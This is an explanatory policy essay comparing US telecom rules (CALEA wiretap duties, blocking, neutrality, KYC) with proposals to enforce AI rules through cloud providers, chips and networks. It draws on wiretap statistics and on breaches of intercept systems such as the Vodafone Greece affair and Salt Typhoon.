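# What telecom wiretap, blocking and neutrality rules teach about enforcing AI rules through networks, clouds and chips

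## What does it mean to enforce an AI rule through infrastructure?

Some laws aim to control people's conduct by regulating a company whose service those people need, rather than regulating the people directly. Lawyers call such a company an intermediary, and telecommunications law has relied heavily on intermediaries. A carrier, meaning a firm that moves other people's communications, may have to help the police listen to a suspect's calls, block a website or keep records about its subscribers, even though the carrier has done nothing wrong.

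Every chatbot depends on chips, data centres, cloud services and networks, which make up the infrastructure layer. Enforcing an AI rule through infrastructure means requiring a firm in that layer to detect, report or stop a breach by somebody else. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues in detail for giving such duties to cloud companies. It points out that airlines already check passengers and refuse boarding to some, banks verify customers and act against illicit payments, and telecom carriers in some countries must store data about their customers' activity.

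### The chain from chip to user

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that help determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, the developer's computers pass enormous amounts of text or other data through the model and gradually adjust the weights to improve the outputs. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the weights without changing them. Both training and inference use processing power, or compute, which engineers measure in operations, each a single multiplication or addition. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together. The resulting weights are a file that anyone who has it can copy.

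The chain begins with a few manufacturers. The American company Nvidia leads in designing AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates in making them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Compute providers, usually cloud companies, install the chips in data centres and rent out their processing power. A model developer uses rented processing power, or its own, to train a model. An AI service then offers the model to the public through an app or a programming interface, and carriers connect users to the service. Each firm in the chain sees different parts of this activity.

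| Link in the chain | What the company can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer or maker | The first buyer, the type and number of chips, the delivery address | A sale, and later support |
| Data-centre operator | The tenant, the electricity draw, the network connections | Power, cooling and entry to the building |
| Compute provider | Names, payment details, log-in addresses, processor hours, traffic between machines | A customer's account or its rented processors |
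| Model developer | Training data, code, weights, test results | A training run or a release |
| AI service | Accounts, payments, prompts and answers | A single answer or a user's account |
| Carrier | The subscriber, the addresses at each end, the timing and volume of traffic | A connection to a chosen address or subscriber |

Most AI proposals rely on what the compute provider can see. Heim and colleagues studied providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers. They found that billing records, which show the hardware a customer rented and for how long, are very hard or impossible for the customer to falsify. Names, addresses and device details are much easier to fake. Providers usually don't see the customer's code and data at all, because they design their services that way. So a cloud company has good evidence of how much computing took place, weaker evidence of who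 did it, and little direct evidence of what it was for.

A carrier can see how much data a subscriber exchanged with a given address, and encryption normally hides the rest. The company running an AI service can read what its users ask, including a request for help with a weapon, but it can't see models that others train or run.

These roles often overlap inside one company. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and offers them to the public. A telephone company asked to report on a subscriber is reporting on a stranger, but a cloud company asked to report on large training runs may have to report on its own research division or on a developer it partly owns. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, which closes the formal gap but leaves the company checking itself.

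### Four kinds of duty

An intermediary may have to give the state access to what passes through its system. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires US carriers to build networks that the authorities can wiretap. The nearest everyday equivalent in AI is a warrant that makes a chatbot company hand over a user's stored conversations.

A duty to block requires a firm to act against a target but not to report anything to the state. Courts in many countries order internet providers to block piracy sites. In AI, a similar duty would require a cloud company to deny a developer access to its processors if the developer lacks a required approval.

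Net neutrality rules require internet providers to carry lawful traffic without blocking, slowing or favouring any of it. AI has no settled counterpart, but one could be a rule that a cloud company must serve rival developers on the same terms as a developer it partly owns. Heim and colleagues noted that US and UK competition authorities were already looking into such relationships between cloud companies and developers by early 2024.

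The remaining duty is to identify and report customers. Australia's data-retention law makes carriers keep information on what their customers do. In early 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities, a know-your-customer (KYC) rule like those banks follow.

The duties conflict in places. A carrier bound to treat all lawful traffic alike needs a clear legal order before it blocks anything. A company can identify a customer without reading the customer's data, but to block a particular model it needs some way to recognise it. Confidential computing, which uses hardware isolation to keep data unreadable to the cloud operator during processing, would leave know-your-customer (KYC) checks intact but make it harder for the operator to inspect the data. Heim and colleagues hope the same technology could let a customer prove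 a specific fact about its work without revealing anything else, though in 2024 this still needed development.

### Why regulators look to infrastructure

Chips are physical objects, so officials can find, count and withhold them, which they cannot do with an algorithm. Several parts of the market also have only a few firms, and one large cloud company may serve many AI developers, so a regulator can reach the developers through those firms. Very few customers rent enough processors to train a leading model, so a rule can exempt everyone else.

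The rough locations of the data centres are known. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, counted the cloud regions, or clusters of linked data centres, run by six big American and Chinese cloud companies in October 2023. It found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries offered the main Nvidia AI chips. Nvidia's H100, then the strongest chip for training, was available in eight regions in the United States and one in the Netherlands. These numbers are three years old, and they leave out privately owned clusters and Google's own chips. The broad implication for enforcement is less likely to have changed, which is that a state can send an inspector to data centres on its territory, but if it has none, it has to persuade a foreign government or company.

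A regulator can know where a data centre is without knowing how many chips it holds. The cloud companies treated the number of chips in each region as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed would or could supply a figure. A regulator that wants to enforce AI rules through infrastructure would need a legal right to that information before it could do much else.

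### Why most AI law addresses developers

American states have mostly regulated AI developers directly. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, has applied since 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish basic information about each new model and report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

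New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same two thresholds. The amended version shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register by that date through a portal that opened on 10 November. The state attorney general has announced a unit to enforce the act, which carries penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Congress could still displace both laws. In June, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described a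 bipartisan House proposal to do so.

It makes sense to start with developers because they choose the training data, run the safety tests and decide when to release a model, and a cloud company sees almost none of that. Politics also played a part in California. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and to keep the ability to shut down those customers' work. SB 53 left out those duties. A California State Assembly analysis described it as much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch", with transparency as its main tool.

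Even so, SB 53 depends on infrastructure in one respect, because its threshold is a quantity of compute. Developers count their own compute, but the statute requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider whether others could verify which developers fall under them. For a developer that rents its processors, the obvious outside party is the cloud company it rents them from.

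### Who could catch a banned training run?

Suppose a law bars a named group from training any model with more than 10^26 operations. A group willing to break the ban will not report itself, so publication and reporting duties are little use, and someone else has to detect the violation.

The group's first option is to rent chips. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. At that speed, one chip would take about 10^11 seconds, or roughly 1.16 million days, to reach the threshold, and 30,000 chips would take 39 days. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, and at 40 per cent of it the run would take a little over three months. Newer chips would take less time.

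A cloud company can do this calculation from its invoices. If a customer has rented less than 1.16 million H100-days, it cannot have crossed the threshold on that company's machines. A larger total shows only that the customer could have crossed it, because the same chips might have trained several smaller models or answered questions from the public. To tell these uses apart, the provider has to look at how the machines behave. Heim and colleagues expect a big training run to keep its chips at a fairly constant level of activity, with regular communication between machines and little traffic to the outside world. They cite research in which software trained on more than 3,000 jobs told ten types of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy. The result is encouraging, but the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves and nobody was trying to hide what they were running. A 5 per cent error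 rate would also mislabel about fifty jobs in every thousand, which is a lot if each error could lead to an investigation of a customer.

Identifying the customer is the harder part. The group would presumably rent through a front company or split the work among several providers so that no single bill looks unusual. Banks call the second tactic structuring. Heim and colleagues suggest adopting banks' enhanced checks, which try to establish who ultimately owns a high-risk customer, and standardising reports so that regulators can add up usage across providers. Without such measures, a cloud company may detect a huge training run without knowing that the barred group is behind it.

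The other firms would see less. The chip maker sold its chips to the cloud company long before and has no part in the rental. An AI service has no prompts to read, because the group is building its own model. The carrier might notice a large transfer of data into the data centre before training, but it may see little during training.

The cloud company can end the run more easily than it can identify it. It can close the account and take back the processors, as providers already do for other reasons. But if the group has saved copies of the partly trained weights elsewhere, it can resume with another provider, and if it has finished training, it can run the model on far fewer chips than training required. In 2024, a cloud company could not recognise that particular model on rented machines without looking at the customer's code or data.

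The group could also buy chips and build its own data centre, where no cloud company would be monitoring what it does. The seller can refuse only at the time of sale, and may not get that chance if the group buys through a reseller. One expert interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues argued that chips reaching China in breach of export controls were probably going into private clusters, because a public cloud that offered them openly would endanger its business with Nvidia. After the sale, detection depends on whoever supplies the building and its electricity, or on the state's inspectors and intelligence services. Only a government with authority over the site could reliably shut the data centre down.

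### Three tests for a duty

In the example, the cloud company has a useful but limited role. Whether such a role is worth creating depends on the answers to three questions, which apply equally to a wiretap law and a rule about chips.

Whether the duty achieves its aim depends on how many breaches it finds or stops, compared with how many move elsewhere and how much lawful activity it catches by mistake. Proof that companies have installed the required equipment or filed the required forms is not enough. For example, a know-your-customer (KYC) rule can produce a lot of paperwork without enforcing anything if honest customers give accurate names and the barred group gives false ones.

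Enforcing an AI rule through infrastructure can create security risks. An intruder may be able to use an access route built for the police. Records can be dangerous too, because a file listing every large training run, with its owner and location, would interest a foreign intelligence service. The risk depends on what the rule requires. Keeping invoices that a company already holds adds less risk than building a way to inspect customers' data or switch off chips remotely.

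Enforcing a rule through infrastructure also means deciding who pays for the equipment and staff and who is liable for mistakes. In the example, the cloud company could mistakenly let the barred group finish its model, or it could cut off a lawful developer in the middle of a training run worth tens of millions of dollars. If the law punishes the company for missing the group but protects it from claims by wrongly suspended customers, it will suspend customers on thin evidence. It will wait for a court order if customers can sue over every suspension and it faces no penalty for missed breaches.

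## What does CALEA make a carrier build, and has it worked?

Police once tapped a telephone by finding the copper wires that ran to the caller's house. Digital switches and mobile phones made that much harder, so in 1994 Congress passed CALEA, which makes carriers prepare for taps in advance. The act gave police no new power to listen. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006) that this power comes from a 1968 law on criminal investigations and a 1978 law on foreign intelligence.

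### The duties and the exceptions

Section 103 of the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994) lists four capabilities. When a court order or other lawful authorisation arrives, a carrier must be able to:

1. isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them as they happen, without picking up anyone else's;
2. isolate the call-identifying information, meaning the numbers or signals that show where each communication came from and where it went, if the carrier can reasonably get it;
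3. deliver both in a format that the government can send over its own lines to a place away from the carrier's premises;
4. do all this unobtrusively, while protecting the privacy of everything outside the order and the secrecy of the tap itself.

Carriers choose how to comply. No law enforcement agency may require a particular design, or forbid a carrier or manufacturer to adopt a new feature. The Congressional Research Service, in *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2025), interprets this to mean that agencies cannot make providers build in access points. That goes a little too far, because a carrier could hardly meet the four requirements without an access point, but the FBI certainly can't dictate its design.

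Encryption is largely outside the act. A carrier has to decrypt a message only if it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. A carrier may therefore sell encryption without keeping a key, in which case it has to give the police only the encrypted data. The act also exempts private networks and information services, a broad category that covers storing, processing and retrieving information "via telecommunications" and expressly includes messaging software.

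Under section 107's safe harbour, a carrier that follows a publicly available standard from an industry association counts as complying with section 103. Anyone who thinks the standard deficient, including the FBI, can ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, to set a better one. This lets the engineers who know the equipment choose the method, but it doesn't guarantee that a given carrier's tap will work when needed. Nex-Tech runs intercepts for other carriers, and its *Calea Third Party Provider FAQ* tells customers that nobody certifies compliance and that the real test is whether a carrier can fulfil an order when it receives one.

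Under the U.S. Code, a court can fine a carrier that violates CALEA up to $10,000 a day, or about $3.65 million a year, but only for days after the court has ordered it to comply, however long the violation had already lasted. To issue that order, the court must find that the police have no reasonable alternative and that available technology makes compliance reasonably achievable, or would have done if the carrier had acted in time. The FCC concluded in *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), an order on responding to a Chinese espionage campaign against carriers known as Salt Typhoon, that it cannot enforce the statute directly. It can punish breaches of its own rules, however, and in 2006 it copied section 103 of CALEA into them for that reason.

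### From the judge to the agency

Most wiretaps concern drugs. Detectives who want to hear a suspected dealer's calls apply to a judge, who can authorise up to 30 days of listening and later extend it. The detectives then serve the order on the suspect's carrier. In *Cisco Architecture for Lawful Intercept in IP Networks*, Baker, Foster and Sharp (2004) describe what happens next on an internet-based network. All three were engineers at Cisco, which makes much of the equipment these networks use.

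Only specially authorised staff at the carrier handle the order. They translate the suspect's name or number into an identity that the network recognises, such as an internet address. They enter this identity, with the type and duration of the intercept, into a mediation device, a computer between the network and the law enforcement agency. In this design, the agency submits the order and receives the data but has no direct control over the network's switches.

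The mediation device sends an encrypted instruction to the router or switch where the suspect's line joins the network. That machine copies the traffic that matches the order and sends the originals along their normal path, because a technically skilled suspect could notice an unfamiliar route or a delay. The instruction expires unless the mediation device keeps renewing it, so a breakdown ends the tap instead of leaving it running beyond its legal authority.

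The copies go back to the mediation device, which converts them to the format the country's agencies use and sends them to the agency's collection point. If two agencies are tapping the same person, the device sends each its own copy, and neither has to know about the other. The American industry standard, J-STD-025, uses separate channels for content and for data about the call. Murman and Clements (2001), in *Intercept Solutions for CALEA*, warned police departments that they would need different equipment for each channel and a way to put the two back together.

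A broadband tap collects much more. Mengel (2016), a network engineer writing on an operators' mailing list, described it as a live copy of all traffic to and from the customer's connection. The agency has to reconstruct messages and web pages from this stream. If the carrier holds the encryption keys, it can pass them on. But if the suspect and a friend have exchanged keys without the carrier's knowledge, the agency gets a complete copy of traffic it can't read. If the suspect uses two internet providers, the agency needs two taps and has to match up the results.

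### How the law reached the internet

In 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration complained to the FCC that some providers had built no intercept capability and were compromising investigations. They wanted the FCC to confirm that CALEA covered broadband and internet telephony. In *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005), the FCC relied for the first time on CALEA's substantial replacement provision.

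The clause lets the FCC treat a company as a carrier if the company provides switching or transmission, its service replaces "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service", and applying the act is in the public interest. The FCC interpreted the second condition as asking whether a service replaced a function of telephone service, so it did not need to show that most customers had given up their telephones. Broadband replaced the use of a telephone line to dial up to the internet, and internet telephony replaced the voice call. In judging the public interest, the FCC gave heavy weight to crime and homeland security, and reasoned that a rule covering every technology alike would not harm competition.

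CALEA exempts information services, and the FCC had already classified broadband as one under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which defines the term in almost the same words. The FCC still applied CALEA to broadband by treating it as a hybrid. The act would cover the part of the service that moves data, but not the provider's email storage, web hosting or domain name lookup.

The American Council on Education, which represents universities, challenged the decision with other groups and lost 2–1 in June 2006. The majority relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, which required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute even if they preferred another. It found several reasons to treat CALEA differently from the 1996 act. CALEA excludes companies only "insofar as" they provide information services, which suggests that a company, or even a single service, can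 be partly covered. CALEA also has the replacement clause, which the 1996 act lacks, and was meant to help law enforcement, while the 1996 act was meant to deregulate. The universities kept the exemption for private networks, but not for the facilities that connect those networks to the public internet.

Judge Harry Edwards dissented. An information service is, by definition, one that a company offers via telecommunications. Edwards argued that if the FCC could regulate the telecommunications part of every such service separately, nothing would remain of the exemption. He called the FCC's reasoning "utter gobbledygook" and thought it should have asked Congress for a new law. But he did not object to covering internet telephony, which does exactly what a telephone does. Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, also objected to the ruling. He complained that it stretched a law for "the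 telephone system of 1994" to cover the internet of 2006, Yost reported for the Associated Press.

Edwards's argument about broadband is hard to answer from the statute's text alone, and the majority didn't claim that the FCC's reading was the best one. An agency trying this now would have to persuade the court that its reading is the best, because the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The FCC might still win, since Congress expressly left it to decide what counts as a replacement, but the case would be much closer.

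### How many taps, and how many readable?

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 1,735 wiretaps authorised by judges, 873 federal and 862 state. The 804 with reported costs averaged $92,963, and one 90-day drug investigation in Michigan cost $2.8 million. These sums cover installation and monitoring but exclude what carriers spent to make their networks tappable. By the end of the year the wiretaps had led to 5,633 arrests and 503 convictions, and more convictions will follow because trials take time.

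Carriers do deliver taps, and the taps help catch people, but it is harder to say how much of this is due to CALEA. The figures don't show how many taps would have failed without the act, or how often a carrier couldn't carry out an order. They also leave out foreign-intelligence wiretaps, which carriers must also support.

Officials encountered encryption in 525 of the wiretaps authorised in 2025, or 30 per cent, and failed to decipher it in 486 of those 525, or 93 per cent. The true share of wiretaps affected may be higher than 30 per cent, because prosecutors filed no report on 329 wiretaps. Excluding those, the share is 37 per cent. The Intercept (2016) calculated from the 2015 report that encryption affected only about a quarter of 1 per cent of wiretaps that year. By 2023 the share was 22 per cent. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials encountered encryption in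 472 of 2,101 wiretaps that year and could not break it in 425. Wiretaps in which officials encountered encryption may still have been useful, since the same suspect may also have made ordinary calls.

The number of wiretaps also fell by 58 per cent over the decade, from 4,148 in 2015 to 1,735 in 2025. Almost the entire fall was in drug cases, which dropped from 3,292 to 887, while wiretaps for all other crimes hardly changed, from 856 to 848. If encryption were the main reason investigators used fewer wiretaps, we would expect fewer in murder and conspiracy cases too, unless drug dealers took to encrypted apps much sooner than other criminals. Enforcement priorities and paperwork explain some of the recent decline. The Drug Enforcement Administration, for example, reported 1,157 wiretaps in 2024 and 416 in 2025, and attributed the higher number to clearing an old backlog.

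These numbers are imprecise. The Administrative Office leaves out reports that fail its quality checks. The law firm Zuckerman Spaeder quotes a 2021 study by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research body, which found that every county prosecutor could have a different idea of what to report and when. A rise from a quarter of 1 per cent to 30 per cent is too large to be explained by poor reporting, but a change of a few percentage points from one year to the next may not reflect a real change.

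### Is the FBI "going dark"?

"Going dark" is the FBI's name for losing access to communications that a judge has allowed it to read. In July 2015, FBI director James Comey told two Senate committees that he needed a way into any communication for which he had a court order (The Intercept, 2015). The FBI has since said on its website that what it calls warrant-proof encryption protects people who exploit children, traffic human beings and sell fentanyl, according to NTD's *FBI Issues Warning About Apple's iPhone Encryption* (2025).

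For years the FBI had trouble proving how big the problem was. In September 2015 Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, argued that the Wiretap Report's tiny numbers were misleading because agents who expect a suspect to use encryption don't pursue a wiretap at all (The Intercept, 2015). She was right that the count leaves out wiretaps that agents never attempted. But the FBI had no better count, and she admitted that it had "done a really bad job collecting empirical data" (The Intercept, 2015). In 2018 the FBI acknowledged that it had seriously overstated how many locked devices it held. Six years later, *FBI Back To Complaining About Encryption*, a hostile Techdirt article, pointed out that the FBI had never published the corrected figure. The 2025 wiretap statistics support the FBI's case better than anything it produced at the time.

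Critics reply that investigators have gained other sources while losing this one. The Congressional Research Service lists call records that show which mobile masts a phone used, email for which the provider holds the key, and files backed up to the cloud. Both sides can cite the investigation of the man who tried to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told Congress that encryption was "an increasingly vexing barrier" and that the FBI might never get into some of the gunman's accounts. The Washington Examiner's *FBI and privacy hawks clash over encryption after Trump assassination attempt* also reported that agents had opened several of his devices and started legal process with 30 companies.

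Few suspects in 1994 left records with 30 companies, so the reply has merit. But it doesn't fully answer the FBI's complaint, because mast records can place two people in the same street without revealing what they were planning. Some substitutes are also more intrusive than a wiretap. Investigators can hack a suspect's phone and read messages before encryption or after decryption, without a carrier's help. In 2026 Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Greg Casar asked Congress's audit office to review how federal agencies hack Americans' devices, according to Law360's *Dems Seek GAO Review Of Federal Agencies Hacking Americans*. Anyone who opposes wider wiretap duties on privacy grounds has to consider that hacking is one of the things police do instead.

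### Why CALEA did not follow the traffic

In 1994, Congress exempted "electronic messaging services", which it defined as software for sharing writing, images or sound between users' own computing devices. This definition describes WhatsApp and Signal well, though neither existed then. When a suspect switches from text messages to one of these apps, the carrier still meets its CALEA obligations by copying the suspect's data and delivering it to the agency. The agency learns when the phone was active, how much data it sent and to which addresses.

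Officials can't read the content because the apps use end-to-end encryption, which keeps the keys only on the devices at each end. Neither the carrier nor the company behind the app has a key, and CALEA doesn't require the app company to build a system that officials can tap. A judge can order the company to assist under the general wiretap law, but the company has no key to hand over.

The FCC also could not easily repeat what it did in 2005. Messaging apps have surely replaced a good deal of telephone use, which is the kind of change the replacement clause covers, but the exemption explicitly names messaging, and only Congress can remove that exemption.

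Proposals to widen CALEA would either cover more kinds of company or require more of each, for instance by making companies keep the ability to decrypt. Neither change would achieve much alone. Messaging companies brought under the law could keep handing over encrypted text if Congress left the encryption exemption in place, and carriers required to decrypt still couldn't read messages that someone else had encrypted. To restore access to content, a law would have to make both changes, which would mean banning end-to-end encryption as people now use it.

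The US government had already tried a technical compromise in the 1990s with the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted communications while the government held a copy of each key in escrow, available with legal authorisation. Researchers found flaws that could defeat the escrow, and the scheme failed. By 2015 cryptographers agreed almost unanimously that any such access would create a vulnerability others could exploit. In January 2025 the Congressional Research Service wrote that researchers had yet to demonstrate a form of access that works only in lawful circumstances.

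The political case was weak as well. In October 2014 Comey asked Congress to update CALEA, and *Now the FBI is asking Congress to weaken iPhone and Android security* (2014) rated his chances as slim. A year later a senior official conceded anonymously that the argument was "just not carrying the day" because people wanted an example such as a child's death or a terrorist attack, and the government had no perfect one.

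Encryption now also faces pressure from other legislation. Mullin (2026), in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote*, warned on 4 December that the annual defence bill might include the STOP CSAM Act, which concerns child sexual abuse material on online platforms. Senator Josh Hawley had announced in July that the Senate version contained it. Mullin writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposes the Act and considers it a threat to everyone who uses encrypted messaging.

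### Writing an AI duty that can follow the activity

CALEA worked for the firms it covered, but lost reach when people began to communicate through firms it had exempted. An AI law that places duties only on companies that rent out processors could lose reach in the same way. A developer can avoid those duties by buying its own chips, as in the earlier example of the banned training run, and some developers will buy their own for ordinary business reasons.

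California's SB 53 avoids this weakness because its threshold counts the operations used in training, whoever owns the machines. But because the duty depends on that number, it would miss a developer who learned to build an equally capable model with less computing. A replacement clause like CALEA's could help with both problems by letting a regulator extend a duty to any service or method that does substantially the same job. Companies would then have less certainty, and a court might well reject an extension, as Judge Edwards would have, unless the legislature had explicitly granted the power.

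Regulators can also be slow to use such a clause. The FCC first used the one in CALEA eleven years after Congress passed the law, and a court upheld the result a year later, when broadband was already common. An AI regulator would need to review its definitions far more often.

Legislators need to write exemptions as carefully as the duty itself. Messaging software was a minor exemption in CALEA in 1994, and it became the main way around the act. In an AI law, the equivalent might be an exemption for a company's internal use of its own processors, or for data that the provider cannot read. Either would be easy to defend when the law passed, but a cloud company whose customers all use confidential computing would be in much the same position as a carrier that delivers a perfect copy of an encrypted call.

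## What security holes has mandated access created?

CALEA requires a carrier to give the police a route into its network and to keep everyone else out of that route. Over the past twenty years, intruders have repeatedly reached such routes or the records that go with them. Mandated access means any technical route into a system that exists because the law requires it. These incidents support three different claims about mandated access, which its critics often treat as a single argument.

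The intercept system may have been the way in, in which case the intruders would not have got in without it. It may have been the target, reached by another path because the intruders wanted what it held. Or it may have made the damage worse by letting them do something they otherwise could not. If the system was only the target, removing it would still leave the network open to the same intruders.

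### The Vodafone Greece wiretaps

Between August 2004 and March 2005, somebody tapped the mobile phones of the Greek prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and about 100 other Vodafone Greece customers, including his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and a US embassy employee. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the case from parliamentary testimony, technical documents and interviews.

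Vodafone's telephone exchanges ran on Ericsson software that handled wiretaps in two parts. One part, inside the exchange, copied calls and sent the copies to the police. The other was a management program where staff entered each court order, so anyone comparing the two could spot a tap without a court order. Vodafone received the copying part in a routine upgrade in early 2003 but had not bought the management program. Its exchanges could therefore tap phones, but its staff had no list of legitimate taps to check against.

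In August 2004 the intruders put their own software into three exchanges. It switched on the copying function directly and sent the calls to at least 14 mobile phones that the intruders had registered. It also hid the tapped numbers, and itself, from Vodafone's technicians, who noticed nothing until 24 January 2005. That day an update to the rogue software stopped some text messages from getting through and set off an automatic failure report. Ericsson then needed more than five weeks to find the cause. On this timeline the tapping lasted about seven months, though later accounts often say ten.

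The evidence for how the taps worked is very strong, because Ericsson recovered the software from the exchanges' backups, rebuilt an approximation of its roughly 6,500 lines and ran it in simulation. The evidence for who did it is poor, because Vodafone kept the exchanges' transaction logs for only five days, wiped other access logs in an upgrade during the investigation, and destroyed the visitors' books. James Bamford, who investigated the case for The Intercept (2015), blamed the US National Security Agency (NSA), according to Boing Boing (2015). Prevelakis and Spinellis could not establish whether the intruders had inside help, though their timeline gives some reason to suspect it. The intruders' phones made no calls after 4 March, the day Ericsson told Vodafone what it had found and three days before technicians isolated the software.

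The exchanges already had a wiretap function, so the intruders didn't have to build one, which saved them much of the work. People capable of writing hidden software for an obscure telephone exchange might have found another way to copy calls. The intruders needed control of the exchanges before they could use the function. Nobody knows how they got that control, and nothing in the case shows that they got it through the function.

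Greek law was not really to blame either, because the decree that set out interception procedures took effect on 10 March 2005, two days after Vodafone's chief executive ordered the rogue software's removal. The security researcher Susan Landau writes in *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen* (2024) that the exchange's wiretap interface followed European standards, and that its designers had modelled it on CALEA's requirements. So wiretap rules written elsewhere gave Vodafone's network a capability that the company had not ordered.

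### Flaws that researchers found first

In 2005 the computer scientist Matt Blaze and his students showed that a suspect could mislead some wiretap equipment about the number being dialled, or make it register a call as finished while the call continued. Those flaws mainly hurt the police, since they help suspects evade wiretaps. Landau also reports that the American industry standard of the time did not require an identity check on whoever connected to the channels carrying the calls and the data about them, which put everyone else at risk.

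In 2010, IBM researcher Tom Cross examined Cisco's design for internet wiretaps and found several problems, one of which could let unauthorised people intercept communications. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) reports that several European carriers had already installed insecure versions. Cross could check the design only because Cisco had published it.

The broadest finding comes from the NSA, which tests equipment before the Defense Department can use it. Dickie George, a former technical director there, told Landau in 2011 that the agency had found security problems in every wiretap-ready switch it tested. This is one person's report of a conversation, and it doesn't include how many switches were tested or how serious the problems were. Complex equipment without a wiretap function has flaws too, so the result doesn't show how many of the problems the wiretap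 function caused. It does show that several large manufacturers submitted insecure products for sensitive government use. Earlier that year, Landau had asked FCC staff whether they examined such switches for likely attacks, and they replied that they had never thought about it.

### Salt Typhoon

In October 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese government, might have reached the systems carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. The group's campaign had become public the month before. Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) reported that the campaign had affected around 80 providers in the United States and abroad, including AT&T, Verizon, Lumen and T-Mobile, and that the hackers had accessed the communications of about 150 prominent people. At the House Energy and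 Commerce Committee hearing *Global Networks at Risk* (2025), Representative Richard Hudson said that at least nine of the providers were American and that the hackers could locate millions of people and record phone calls. According to ComplexDiscovery, Beijing disputes the findings of an August 2026 House committee report on the campaign.

It is unclear how long the hackers stayed. The first press reports said they had been inside for months or longer, and US investigators had been looking into the breach since late spring or early summer 2024. In December 2024 a senior official still could not say with certainty that they had gone, The Record reported. A year later, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack* said carriers had supplied no evidence of removing them. The FCC is more optimistic, and points out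 that carriers agreed in 2025 to patch equipment faster, review access, and search harder for intruders. Those steps are sensible, but agreeing to them does not show that the hackers have left.

Several prominent critics have said that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems. Landau wrote in November 2024 that the breach "almost certainly occurred as a result of" CALEA, and suggested that the hackers might have entered through one of the companies that handle wiretaps for smaller carriers. The security writer Bruce Schneier said that Salt Typhoon used the access CALEA requires (Schneier (2025), in *Arguing Against CALEA*). Blaze told Congress that CALEA had made the hack possible, according to The Washington Times (2025). Senator Maria Cantwell said that the hackers had "exploited the wiretapping system" (Cantwell (2025), in *Senator Cantwell Opening Statement and Q&A*), which could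 mean that they entered through it or that they used it once inside.

Official accounts suggest otherwise. In December 2024, three weeks after Landau's article, a senior FBI official told reporters that the hackers had accessed the wiretap systems but had not necessarily entered through them in every case. At two of the victims, forensic analysis showed that the hackers had explored other parts of the network before moving to the CALEA system, Nextgov/FCW reported. The FCC, relying on an advisory from the NSA and other agencies, states that the attackers used publicly known flaws and "other avoidable weaknesses", rather than previously unknown flaws. Those weaknesses included unpatched software, weak passwords and log-ins that required only a password, according to CyberScoop.

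The FCC's statement doesn't quite settle whether the attackers got in through the wiretap system, because a wiretap server can have a publicly known flaw just as a router can. The forensic evidence is stronger, but it covers only two victims. The FBI also depends on wiretaps, so it has a reason to play down their role in the breach. On this evidence, the attackers did not get in through the wiretap system at two companies, and nobody has publicly shown that they did at any of the others.

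There is much less doubt that it was a target. In November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, jointly confirmed that the hackers had copied information subject to law enforcement requests under court orders. The hackers had also stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics.

The stolen information probably made the damage to American intelligence much worse. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Senate that, judging from early reports, China would be able to see foreign-intelligence wiretap orders and so learn which of its agents the United States had detected (CSIS's *Communications Networks Safety and Security*). Landau compared the potential loss to putting Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who spied for Moscow, in charge of the FBI's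 Russian counterintelligence. The hackers also took ordinary customers' call records. Carriers would keep these records for business purposes even without CALEA, so hackers with the same access could have taken them anyway. The hackers recorded some calls too, but none of the official statements establishes whether they used the carriers' own wiretap equipment to do it.

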